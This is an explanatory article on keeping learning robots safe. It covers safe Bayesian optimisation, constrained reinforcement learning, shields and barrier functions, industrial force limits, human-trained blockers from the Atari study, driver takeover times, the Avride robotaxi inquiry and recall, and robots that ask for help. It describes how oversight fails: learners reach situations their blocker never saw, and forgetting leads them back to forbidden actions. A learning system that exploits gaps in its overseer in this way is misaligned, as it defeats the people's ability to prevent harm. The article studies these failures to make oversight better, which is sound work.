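Safe sets grow slowly when a machine has many settings, because each trial covers only a tiny part of the space around it. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) tried SafeOpt on an artificial problem with 1,000 settings and found that it could not expand the safe set beyond its starting points.

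Their alternative, HdSafeBO, reverses SafeOpt's rule and admits a setting if the upper bound on its safety clears the threshold. If the robot's model predicts a gap of 3 millimetres, give or take 4, at a given speed, SafeOpt rules that speed out because the lower bound is negative, but HdSafeBO may try it because the upper bound is 7. HdSafeBO also compresses the settings into fewer dimensions and searches close to the best safe result so far.

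Wei and colleagues tested it on one paraplegic patient. Starting from 132 patterns based on clinical knowledge, they ran 504 more trials in a month and improved control of seven of the eight muscles they targeted. Three patterns were unsafe and made the patient's legs move sharply, but caused no pain or injury.

That is a good record, but the algorithm's guarantee can't explain it. The upper-bound rule applies only when the builders set the required probability that each trial is safe below one half. In the artificial test, about 19% of the settings the algorithm tried were unsafe. The clinicians had restricted the range of patterns in advance, which probably did much to keep the patient safe. Wei and colleagues warn that their method may make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

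### Fixed limits in recent trials

Several trials from 2025 and 2026 use simpler restrictions than a growing safe set. Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, tuned a powered leg brace on three people walking on a treadmill. The brace could add at most 30% of the turning force the wearer's own hip was producing, with a delay of at most 0.375 seconds. Within those limits the algorithm could try any setting, and its first three choices were random.

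Each person spent three minutes on each of 24 settings while the researchers measured comfort and energy use. The resulting model correctly predicted 17 of 18 comparisons between new settings. All three people found long delays uncomfortable and inefficient, and one was most comfortable with the motors off. Trying bad settings was acceptable here because the limits kept the consequences mild. Participants in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) started more gently, practising with a hip exoskeleton at low power before the tuning began.

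A fixed limit can make a machine safe without making it useful. *Feasibility and Effectiveness of Personalized Home‐Based Neurostimulation for Teachers Experiencing Work‐Related Rumination* (Ciobotaru, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested weak electrical brain stimulation meant to help teachers stop dwelling on work. The algorithm learned from 399 home sessions with 67 teachers, with the current limited to 1.6 milliamps. In a double-blind test on 38 other teachers, the stimulation caused no worse side effects than fake stimulation, but it was no better at reducing how much they dwelt on work. *Personalized home based neurostimulation via AI optimization augments sustained attention* (Cohen Kadosh, Ciobotaru and colleagues, 2025) reported that a similar approach did improve sustained attention.

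Fixed limits also have to suit the most sensitive person. According to *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and the safe range differs between patients. Its simulations showed that when the effects of treatment are small, standard optimisers too often try the edges of the permitted range, including the highest permitted current.

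In *Improving muscle recruitment via multi-electrode transcutaneous spinal cord stimulation*, Zorkot, Shokur and colleagues (2026) set a separate limit on the current for each person. They stimulated the spinal cords of 14 healthy volunteers through the skin and raised the current in steps to the most that each could tolerate. An algorithm then picked the best electrode and current from the recordings. But this procedure relies on the person feeling discomfort, and someone with a spinal injury may not feel it.

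In drug dosing, a doctor can approve each action before it takes effect. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to receive insulin doses recommended by an AI system or chosen by senior physicians. Over five days, blood sugar was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the AI system and 73.6% with the physicians, which met the trial's goal of showing that the system was not meaningfully worse. Nobody had severe low blood sugar. Doctors checked every AI recommendation and accepted 752 of 760, so the trial shows that the system is safe under supervision, but not what the other eight doses would have done. Insulin dosing leaves time for this kind of review, but a person can't approve every movement of a robot arm that chooses ten a second.

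### Limits that hold only on average

A robot policy may contain millions of adjustable numbers, far too many for methods that gradually expand a safe set. *Constrained reinforcement learning* instead trains the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping expected harm under a limit. The usual method subtracts a weighted penalty for harm from the reward and maximises the result. Training raises the weight when expected harm is over the limit and lowers it when expected harm is under.

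Suppose a fast handover earns 1 point and a slow one 0.8. A fast handover presses too hard on the person's hand 2% of the time, and a slow one never does. The builders set a limit of one hard press per 1,000 handovers. With a penalty of 5 points per hard press, a fast handover still averages 0.9 points, so the robot keeps choosing it. It switches to the slow one only when the penalty is above 10. Until then, the robot presses too hard about 20 times in every 1,000 handovers, and without those hard presses, training can't reveal that the penalty is too low.

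The finished policy may meet the limit, but that doesn't help the people who were near the robot during training. Wei and colleagues point out the same weakness in constrained Bayesian optimisation, which looks for a safe final setting but ignores safety during the search.

Even the finished policy may be riskier than it needs to be. The most rewarding policy within this limit makes 5% of its handovers fast, which reaches the limit because 2% of 5% is one in 1,000.

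An average can also hide who gets hurt. If a child takes one cup in ten and is the only person the robot presses too hard, one hard press per 1,000 handovers overall means one per 100 for the child. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for simulated diabetes patients, where a good average can hide low blood sugar in the most vulnerable. The limit in SOOPER, the method that trained the race car, is also an average.

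### Overriding unsafe commands

To protect people during training, the system has to apply limits to each command before it reaches the motors. A *shield* is software that checks commands and replaces unsafe ones. It can work with any policy, including one that has learned nothing yet.

The simplest restriction keeps each command within a fixed range. The insulin controller that Zhang, Han and colleagues tested in simulation has a safety layer that moves any dose outside programmed bounds back inside them. This prevents a single huge dose. But insulin keeps working for hours, so several permitted doses close together could still add up to too much.

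A more capable shield looks ahead. Its builders write down a safety rule, such as "the arm must never hit the shelf", and a model of what can happen after each action. They work out every state from which the robot can keep obeying the rule, whatever happens within the model. While the robot runs, the shield blocks any action that would take it outside those states. If the arm is swinging towards the shelf, the shield has to brake it while there is still room to stop.

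A *control barrier function* applies the same idea to continuous movement. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and require that

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number. The closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach.

For example, let h be the distance from the gripper to a person's face, minus 10 centimetres, and let α be 2 per second. At 60 centimetres from the face, h is 50, so the distance may shrink by up to 100 centimetres per second. At 35 centimetres the limit is 50 centimetres per second, and at 10 centimetres it is zero. If the policy outputs a command that would shrink the distance by 80 centimetres per second when the gripper is 35 centimetres away, the software sends the closest permitted command instead, which shrinks it by 50 centimetres per second.

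The distance also shrinks when the person moves. If someone 20 centimetres away leans in at 60 centimetres per second, the formula allows a closing speed of only 20 centimetres per second, so the gripper must back away at 40. If it can back away at only 30, or there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the formula and the guarantee fails.

For the guarantee to hold, the builders must therefore know:

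- where the person is, to within a known error;
- how fast the person might move;
- how the arm responds to commands, including any delay;
- that the motors can always carry out at least one permitted command.

The person is the hardest thing to account for. If a teapot hides someone's face from the camera, the software may calculate a safe distance from where the face used to be. A barrier function also protects only against the dangers its builders wrote into it, so one that keeps the gripper away from faces does nothing about a loose lid.

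### Speed, distance and force

Safety rules for industrial robots rely on cruder limits that engineers can measure. The 2025 edition of the main international standard, ISO 10218, includes much of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people. These documents cover factories rather than home kitchens, but the same physics applies in both.

One option is to make the robot stop before a person can reach it. The required distance is the sum of how far the person walks before the robot has stopped, how far the robot moves before it reacts, and how far it moves while braking. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves towards them at 0.5. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to stop, and travels 0.08 metres while braking:

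1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.77 metres

The standard then adds margins for errors in measuring positions and for how far a hand can reach past a sensor before it is detected. The person's movement accounts for 0.64 of the 0.77 metres. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it can stop sooner. With the same brakes, the distance falls to about 0.44 metres at half the speed and rises to about 1.5 metres at double the speed.

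A robot that always stops 0.77 metres away from people cannot hand anyone a cup. Contact has to be harmless for a handover, so ISO/TS 15066 also limits force and pressure for different parts of the body. The force limit for the hand is 140 newtons in steady contact and 280 in a brief impact. For the face it is 65 newtons in steady contact, with no higher allowance for impacts.

Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the hand as a small mass on a spring:

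maximum speed = force limit ÷ √(spring stiffness × combined mass)

The specification gives the hand a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. For an arm with 12 kilograms of moving parts and a half-kilogram cup, the combined mass is about 0.55 kilograms, because the light hand recoils from the heavier arm. The maximum speed is about 1.4 metres per second. A sharp edge lowers this speed because it concentrates the force on a smaller area. A hand trapped against the table can't recoil, so the lower limit for steady pressure applies.

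These limits protect against bruises and crushing, but not scalds. A nudge far below 280 newtons can tip a full cup of hot tea over someone's wrist. The builders have to assess that danger separately, and might allow only lukewarm drinks or cups with locked lids while the robot is learning.

#### What the limits cost

A kitchen robot loses little time by moving slowly. At 25 centimetres per second, the last 0.77 metres of a handover take about three seconds, compared with one and a half at 50. At 200 handovers a day, the slower speed adds about five minutes. A factory robot may repeat a movement thousands of times a day and stop whenever someone walks past, so it can lose much more time.

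A speed limit also hinders learning, though this is harder to see. A robot that has only moved slowly has no data on higher speeds, so it will be in unfamiliar situations again if its builders later raise the limit. The builders can treat the limit like a safe set and raise it in small steps, checking for near misses before each increase.

A shield can also corrupt the training data. Suppose the policy commands a fast swing, the shield slows it down and the cup arrives safely. If the software records only the policy's command, training will treat the fast swing as a success. The policy may then depend on the shield and become more dangerous without it. To prevent this, engineers can record the command that the motors actually received and penalise the policy each time the shield changes a command.

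## Having a person watch and stop the machine

A person watching the robot can stop the arm when they see a danger that the builders of its shield never listed, such as a cracked cup or a child reaching up from below the table. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) called human oversight the only existing way to avoid every accident in a complex real-world task. But nobody can watch a learner through 100 million decisions, so the team trained software to learn from a person when to step in and then take over from them.

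### Training a blocker

Saunders and colleagues tested the idea on programs learning to play Atari video games. Their method, *human intervention reinforcement learning*, has three stages:

1. A person watches a new learner play a slowed-down game. Before each action takes effect, the person can block it and substitute a safe one, and the learner then receives a penalty instead of its usual reward. The software records each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. In the experiment this took about 4.5 hours.
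2. With the game paused, a neural network learns to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the person would have blocked it. This network is the *blocker*.
3. The person leaves and the game returns to normal speed. The learner trains for another 12 to 24 hours while the blocker checks every action. The blocker stays in place permanently, however skilled the learner becomes.

Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the researchers chose one event in each game to treat as one:

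| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the learner had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Road Runner result is a fifty-fold improvement, but it still means one death every 10,000 frames. A kitchen robot that chooses ten movements a second would make that many choices in about 17 minutes.

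The games with perfect results also had the simplest dangers. An engineer could have written a rule to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen, much like the virtual walls that stop a robot arm. Human judgement is most useful for dangers that are hard to put into a rule. Road Runner came closest to having such dangers, and the blocker still made mistakes in that game.

#### Missed dangers and false alarms

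The blocker scores each proposed action and blocks it if the score is above a cut-off. Saunders and colleagues set the cut-off low so that the blocker would miss as few dangerous actions as possible, even though it would also block some safe ones. If it blocks so many that the learner can't learn the task, the researchers can raise the cut-off. In a kitchen, wrongly stopping one safe handover in 20 wastes a few minutes a day, but a blocker that misses one dangerous handover in 20 catches only 95% of them, the same share of errors that the person in the harm budget caught.

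The Pong blocker learned from 120 dangerous examples. If it caught another 120 without a miss, we could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about one in 40.

An early version of the Road Runner blocker seemed to work at first. But after 16 million frames, the learner had reached situations that were missing from the blocker's training data. The blocker missed the danger there, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers went through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

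A learner that uses trial and error tends to find gaps like this, just as it exploits flaws in a simulator. Testing on data from the first few hours can't reveal the problem, because a skilled learner gets into different situations than a beginner. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for more oversight as the learner's behaviour changes.

The Pong blocker was more robust: it stopped every catastrophe when the researchers used it with learners of other designs, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. When the danger is this simple, one blocker could protect several different robots.

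#### Errors that someone can still prevent

Blocking an action at the last moment works only if a safe alternative is still available. Saunders and colleagues call errors that can be prevented this way *locally avoidable*, and they chose only such errors for their experiment. In Pong, the player can always move the paddle up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Blocking the last action may not prevent a lost point, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

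In the kitchen, opening the gripper too early is locally avoidable because the blocker can keep it closed. Spilling tea from an overfull cup carried at high speed may not be, because once the tea starts to climb the side of the cup, it will spill whether the robot brakes or keeps going. To prevent the spill, the person would have to object when the robot fills the cup or starts to speed up. The overseers in the Atari experiment needed no skill at the games, but someone watching for errors that develop over several seconds has to understand the task well enough to predict them.

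The system also needs a safe action to replace the one it blocks. In Pong, the blocker always replaced a dangerous action with "up". Another technique made the learner choose again and always left it at least one permitted action. A kitchen robot has no default action like "up", since even freezing isn't always safe.

### Why penalties were not enough

Saunders and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which was to punish dangerous actions and let the learner learn to avoid them. A person blocked catastrophes at the start, as before, but afterwards the learner received a penalty for causing one instead of being blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could gain, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile.

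A learner trained this way has to cause some catastrophes to find out about the penalty, and the hope was that it would soon stop. In all three games it caused far fewer catastrophes than a learner with no oversight, but the rate never appeared to approach zero.

A learner can return to a dangerous action after learning to avoid it, as Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) explain in a shorter version of *Trial without Error*. Once the learner avoids the action, its new experience no longer includes examples of it. Training the neural network on that experience gradually erases what it had learned about the danger, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The learner then tries the action again, receives the penalty and has to relearn the lesson.

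The 2017 paper tested this explanation by counting how often a learner that had mastered Pong still attempted the forbidden move, with the blocker there to stop it. Some attempts might have come from randomness in the learner's choices instead of forgetting, so the researchers varied both:

| How the learner chose actions | Attempts per 1,000 games while still training | Attempts per 1,000 games with training off |
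|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 12 | 3 |
| Always its top-rated action | 79 | 0 |

Switching off training helped, but removing the randomness while training continued did not. The probability that the trained learner gave to a catastrophic action also kept changing, ranging from one in a billion to three in ten.

A kitchen robot that scalded someone in its first week could forget what it learned and do so again after months of safe handovers, if it trained only on recent ones. With a blocker, the lapse leads to a blocked movement and a new penalty. The blocker doesn't forget in the same way, because its training has finished.

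### What it costs to train an overseer

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for how long the person has to watch:

total time = time per label × observations per dangerous one × dangerous examples needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was dangerous, and the blocker needed 120 dangerous examples. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours, of the person's time.

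The total was this low because the danger was easy to recognise and the learner at first kept attempting the forbidden move, which was taking the paddle to the bottom of the screen. After about 200,000 frames it had mostly stopped, and only about one observation in 100,000 was dangerous. If the learner had been this careful from the start, a person spending 0.8 seconds on each observation would have needed about 110 days of watching around the clock to collect the same 120 examples for training the blocker. At eight hours a day, it would have taken 333 days.

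When a robot makes fewer mistakes, both the robot and its blocker have fewer corrections to learn from, so the blocker takes longer to train. But the remaining risk may still be too high. If a robot makes ten movements a second and one in 100,000 is dangerous, it makes a dangerous movement about every 2.8 hours. Such a robot is too dangerous to leave alone, even though its mistakes are too rare to train a blocker quickly.

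A physical robot can only produce examples as fast as it works. If one handover in 5,000 is dangerous and the blocker needs 120 examples of danger, the robot has to make 600,000 handovers, which takes more than eight years at 200 a day. Robots in a hundred kitchens could make that many in a month, but each kitchen would need someone watching.

Oversight takes even longer when some dangers appear only late in a task. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off ledges in many rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimated that learners of the time might take 100 million frames to reach all those rooms, and that a person would need at least a year to oversee them. They concluded that their version of the method would not scale to such games.

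They suggest several ways to reduce the time the person spends watching. The learner could seek out dangerous actions early, so that the person sees many of them per hour. A kitchen robot could do this in an empty room, with cold water and plastic cups. The person could also give a reason for each block, such as "the lid is loose", which might help the blocker learn from fewer examples. Or the person could take breaks while the learner is in familiar, safe situations, if software reliably calls them back in time.

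Interventions can also train the policy itself, as in HG-DAgger. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018), a person first demonstrated how to land a drone on a small platform. A policy trained on those demonstrations then flew the drone while the person watched, ready to take over. Training on both the demonstrations and the takeovers gave better landings than demonstrations alone for the same amount of human interaction, and used 32% less data on average. But the drone flew only in a simulator, so a late takeover could not hurt anyone.

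### How quickly a person can react

The Atari researchers could slow the game down enough to judge each action. People working beside a robot arm can't always slow the arm down. If it is moving at 0.5 metres per second towards a hand 0.2 metres away, the person has 0.4 seconds to stop it.

*Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* gives average human reaction times of about 0.25 seconds to something seen, 0.17 to a sound and 0.15 to a touch. The arm travels 12.5 centimetres in the 0.25 seconds a person takes to react to what they see. With the same response and braking times as in the stopping-distance example, it travels another 5 centimetres before it responds to the stop button and 8 more while braking. It therefore needs 25.5 centimetres to stop, and hits the hand even if the person's finger is already on the button.

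At half the speed, the same stages take up about 11 centimetres. That leaves 9 centimetres, or a little over a third of a second, for the person to decide that the movement is wrong and press the button. This may still be too short, because every good handover also begins with the gripper moving towards a hand, so a bad movement may not look wrong until the gripper has covered most of the distance.

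Slowing the arm also does not slow a falling cup. A cup that slips out of the gripper drops 20 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, before an average person has begun to react.

#### Taking over a car

Stopping a robot arm takes one press of a button, but someone who takes over a car has to understand the traffic and then steer or brake correctly. Researchers usually measure how quickly drivers take over by having a car drive itself until it asks the driver to take control. *Takeover time* is the time from that request to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake.

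*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the transfer of control between vehicles and drivers. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, although the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated a shorter average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers.

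The average takeover time understates the problem, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, the average was 3.98 seconds and the longest was 16.30 seconds. A car that allowed four seconds for a takeover would have given many of those drivers too little time.

Drivers also need time to regain control of the car after they first touch the controls. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found that drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. At 20 miles per hour, a car travels about 63 metres in those seven seconds.

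Some cars allow far less time than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations where their automated steering let them drift out of the lane. On average, the warnings came only about half a second before the car left the lane.

An operator in a test car should be able to act faster than many drivers in these studies, some of whom were busy with something else when the request came. But the operator often gets no request and has to notice the mistake without help.

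### Losing attention while nothing happens

People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which target detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

A drop of that size would matter a lot in the kitchen. In the harm budget, a person who caught 95% of 200 errors let 10 through. If the catch rate fell to 80%, 40 would get through, and the expected number of injuries would rise from 0.1 to 0.4. The person might not notice any decline, because they would still be catching four out of five errors.

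Having too little to do is one cause. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) describes how driving a partly automated car on a motorway is monotonous and demands very little, yet the driver must still respond when the automation fails. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists other causes, including long periods on the task and infrequent critical events.

A safer learner produces fewer critical events. In the Pong experiment, the person labelled a dangerous attempt about every two minutes on average. At one attempt per 100,000 observations, the average gap would have been 22 hours, and about 70% of eight-hour shifts would have contained no dangerous attempt. So as the learner improves, the person takes longer to collect examples and becomes more likely to miss the ones that occur.

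Failures to respond can be fatal. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford cars with partial driving automation hit other vehicles, killing three people in total. According to the records, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered in the moments before either crash. Inattention may not fully explain the crashes, because the board also listed alcohol-impaired driving among the safety issues.

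### Test cars with a person at the wheel

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads often put a trained safety driver in the driver's seat. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects reports of crashes involving these cars. Espeland (2026) analysed the reports from July 2021 to June 2025 in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*. In 38 crashes, a car with a safety driver aboard ran into something ahead of it, such as debris, a parked vehicle or an animal. The automation was still driving at impact in 21 of them, and the safety driver had deliberately switched it off in 10.

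Sideswipes showed a different pattern. In 10 cases, a car with a safety driver aboard struck a vehicle travelling in the same direction. In eight of them, the driver had deliberately switched off the automation. The counts do not show whether those drivers acted too late or steered into the other vehicle. They also cannot show what share of errors safety drivers catch, because crash reports do not include the crashes that drivers prevent.

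#### The Avride inquiry

Avride's robotaxis began carrying Uber passengers in Dallas in December 2025, and NHTSA opened an inquiry (PE26003) on 6 May 2026. The opening document, NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. In every crash, the software was driving and an operator sat in the driver's seat.

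NHTSA's staff watched video of each crash. Some cars had changed lanes into vehicles beside them. Others had failed to slow for traffic ahead or had hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

The crashes damaged property and led to one claim of a minor injury, after a car hit the open door of a parked pickup truck at 14 miles per hour. According to Platform Aeronaut's copy of the report, *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), Avride later changed the entry to "no injury" because the other party had supplied no evidence.

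It is less clear what the operators did. The Next Web's *Uber's robotaxi partner crashed 16 times in four months* states that the operator tried to intervene in only one of the 16 crashes. But the crash reports don't always include the operator's actions. In one crash, an Avride car travelling at 20 miles per hour came up behind a parked pickup truck, began to change lanes and hit a van alongside. Platform Aeronaut's account doesn't mention whether the operator tried to brake or steer. The safer conclusion is that only one report describes an attempt to intervene.

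Avride told Reuters that most of its cars had been moving slowly and that other road users had set off many of the incidents (Shepardson, 2026). It told The Autopian that incidents had "steadily declined" relative to mileage while its operations grew (*This Autonomous Vehicle Firm is Being Investigated For Crashes With Safety Drivers*).

That may well be true, but the statement included no figures. *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you've never heard of* (Koetsier, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the cars had driven more than 2 million autonomous miles. Avride's commercial chief, Sergei Kirillov, said the company was approaching or exceeding some human safety measures but was not ready to publish its own figures. Even a published crash rate would describe the car and its operator together, so it would be weak evidence of how safe the driverless service Avride plans for 2027 would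 be.

#### The recall

In August 2026 Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), reports 21 incidents, compared with 16 in the regulator's opening document. The software could make a car veer, merge or change lanes without leaving a safe gap to the vehicle beside it. This could happen with so little warning that the operator had "inadequate time to intervene effectively".

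If a car moves sideways at one metre per second and the next vehicle is one metre away, they collide after one second. The average takeover in the manufacturers' data took 1.14 seconds, so even an alert operator may be unable to prevent such a crash.

That explanation does not fit every crash in the inquiry. When a car fails to slow for a stopped vehicle or a stationary object, an attentive operator can usually see the obstacle well before the impact, but may keep expecting the car to brake until it is too late to brake themselves. The recall covers only sideways movements, so it does not explain those crashes.

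Avride identified the defect by reviewing the incidents and its records of near misses and times the automation had disengaged. According to the filing, it had already fixed the problem by then, through three software updates that reached every car by 27 April, nine days before the inquiry opened. The updates restrict sideways movements and prevent a lane change when the software detects a possible conflict. A further update in July added a collision warning, so the operator no longer has to spot the mistake unaided.

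## Having the machine ask for help

Avride's collision warning still needs an operator in the driver's seat. If a machine could predict when it was likely to go wrong, the person could do something else until it asked for help. Researchers call this arrangement *robot-gated*, and use *human-gated* for one in which a person watches and decides when to step in.

A robot-gated system saves human attention, but it depends on the robot predicting its own mistakes. If the robot is about to tip tea over someone's wrist but its software rates the movement as normal, it won't ask for help and nobody will step in. A person watching might have caught this *silent error*, though watchers often react late. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping.

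### Signs that the robot needs help

One approach is to predict how far the robot's action will be from the expert's. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to make this prediction from the camera image, without asking the expert. If the network predicts a large enough gap in steering angle, the expert takes over. In a racing simulator, a cloned policy with this safeguard completed every test lap, and the expert drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. But the expert was a program that knew every car's exact position and could take over instantly.

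The size of the gap between the learner's action and the expert's doesn't show how dangerous the gap is, since a small error matters more next to a hand than in open air. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore added a measure of uncertainty. They trained several copies of the policy, which tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. The learner acts only if its copies agree and their average action is close to the expert's. Checking the second condition still requires the expert's action each time, but checking the first doesn't.

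Menda and colleagues assume that experts keep well away from danger, so an unfamiliar situation is probably closer to failure. Their tests, all in simulation, supported this for a pendulum and a running robot. But in a handover, every demonstration brings the cup close to a hand, so the copies may all agree there even though a small mistake could hurt someone.

### Asking within a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, point out this weakness with the example of a robot that moves a fork towards a person's mouth. Their method also estimates *risk*, which is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will finish the task from its current state, with a discount for slow completion. It works as follows:

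1. At each step, the software measures novelty by how much the copies' actions differ, and uses a separate network to estimate risk.
2. The robot asks for help if either number is above its threshold.
3. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to theirs and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds stops control from switching back and forth.

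The builders choose a budget for requests, such as 1% of steps, and the software sets the thresholds for asking from the scores of all the states the robot has visited. With 10,000 recorded steps, it sets the novelty threshold so that 100 of them score above it, and does the same for risk. Each signal has its own 1%, so the total can approach 2%. In one test, novelty triggered a request on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

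This budget controls how often the robot asks for help, but not how many dangerous steps it misses. If 3% of steps are dangerous, a robot that asks on 2% has to miss some. The risk estimate also covers only failure at the task, so a robot that delivers a full cup but bangs it into someone's knuckles counts as successful.

In a simulated test of ThriftyDAgger, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. It learned from 30 demonstrations and then from 10,000 steps during which it could ask a human operator for help. Afterwards it succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, in which a human decides when to intervene. With either the novelty signal or the risk signal removed, it succeeded in only 49. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the operator less often in training, but the operator's interventions were longer. The operator supplied about 44 actions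 per successful attempt, compared with 20 for HG-DAgger, so the extra teaching may explain part of the improvement.

When it could ask for help, the trained robot succeeded in all 20 attempts and asked an average of 1.35 times per attempt. At that rate, a kitchen robot making 200 attempts a day would ask for help 270 times.

### Predicting when a person would step in

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that a fixed novelty threshold can keep a robot asking about things it has already mastered. In their method, AIM, an expert watches the first two runs and corrects the learner. From these corrections, a network learns to score the expert's actions −1 and the learner's actions +1 when they differ too much from the expert's. The learner asks for help when its next action scores high. As it improves, fewer of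 its actions get a +1, so it asks less often.

The training also passes part of each score back to earlier steps, so a high score can signal a mistake before it happens. Without this, success in a driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%.

Cai and colleagues allowed each method up to 2,000 steps of expert involvement, then tested the learner alone:

| Test | Expert steps, AIM | Expert steps, ThriftyDAgger | Failures, AIM | Failures, ThriftyDAgger | Failures, expert |
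|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,900 | 2,000 | 18% | 42% | 16% |
| Finding a way through four rooms | 400 | 2,000 | 37% | 58% | 22% |

AIM saved hardly any expert steps in the driving test but learned much more from the steps it used. In the four rooms it saved about 1,600 steps, although more than a third of its attempts still failed. The experts in both tests were neural networks, which answered at once and never got tired or distracted.

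In November 2026, *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* described a different way to catch errors early, in which the person still decides when to step in. A headset shows the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds as a coloured trail in the room, and updates it every half second. If the trail leads to a mistake, the person takes over before the robot makes it. The software predicts only the robot's movement, so the person has to work out what that movement will do to the cup.

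The researchers compared this with HG-DAgger on four physical tasks, including folding a towel and putting a carrot in a pot, with 25 trials per condition. Average success rose from 44.0% to 70.3% with one type of policy and from 57.8% to 76.9% with another, so about 30% and 23% of attempts still failed. Both methods used five correction runs, and the researchers reported no saving in human steps. The person also has to watch throughout.

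Earlier correction explains only part of the improvement, because the new method also trained on the movements the person had rejected. When the researchers used plain cloning for both kinds of correction, early corrections gave better results on two tasks, the same on one and worse on towel folding.

Software could take over some of the person's forecasting. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector that looks for failure in the current camera image with a model that predicts the result of an action before the robot carries it out. In principle, such a system could ask for help while the cup is still upright.

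### False alarms and silent errors

Suppose the kitchen robot performs 10,000 handovers, 200 of which would go wrong without help. Its detector catches 90% of these errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the good handovers. The robot then makes 180 useful requests for help and 490 needless ones, and fails to ask before 20 errors.

The robot asks for help when the detector's risk score is above a threshold, which involves the same trade-off as the blocker's cut-off. If the scores of good and bad handovers follow two bell curves of the same width, the same detector gives these results:

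| Threshold | Errors caught | Good handovers flagged | Useful requests | Needless requests | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 73% | 1% | 145 | 98 | 55 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 20 |
| Low | 98% | 20% | 196 | 1,960 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds about 11 needless requests for each extra error caught. Lowering it from medium to low adds about 92, which is too many to prevent a splash on the counter but may be worthwhile to prevent a scald.

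Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as the number of requests times the switching and helping time for each. If each of the 670 requests at the medium threshold takes five seconds of switching and ten of helping, the total is about 2.8 hours, compared with about 28 hours to watch 10,000 ten-second handovers. But 20 errors get through, twice as many as with the watcher in the harm budget, so expected injuries double to 0.2. Even that figure assumes that every answer arrives in time and prevents the error.

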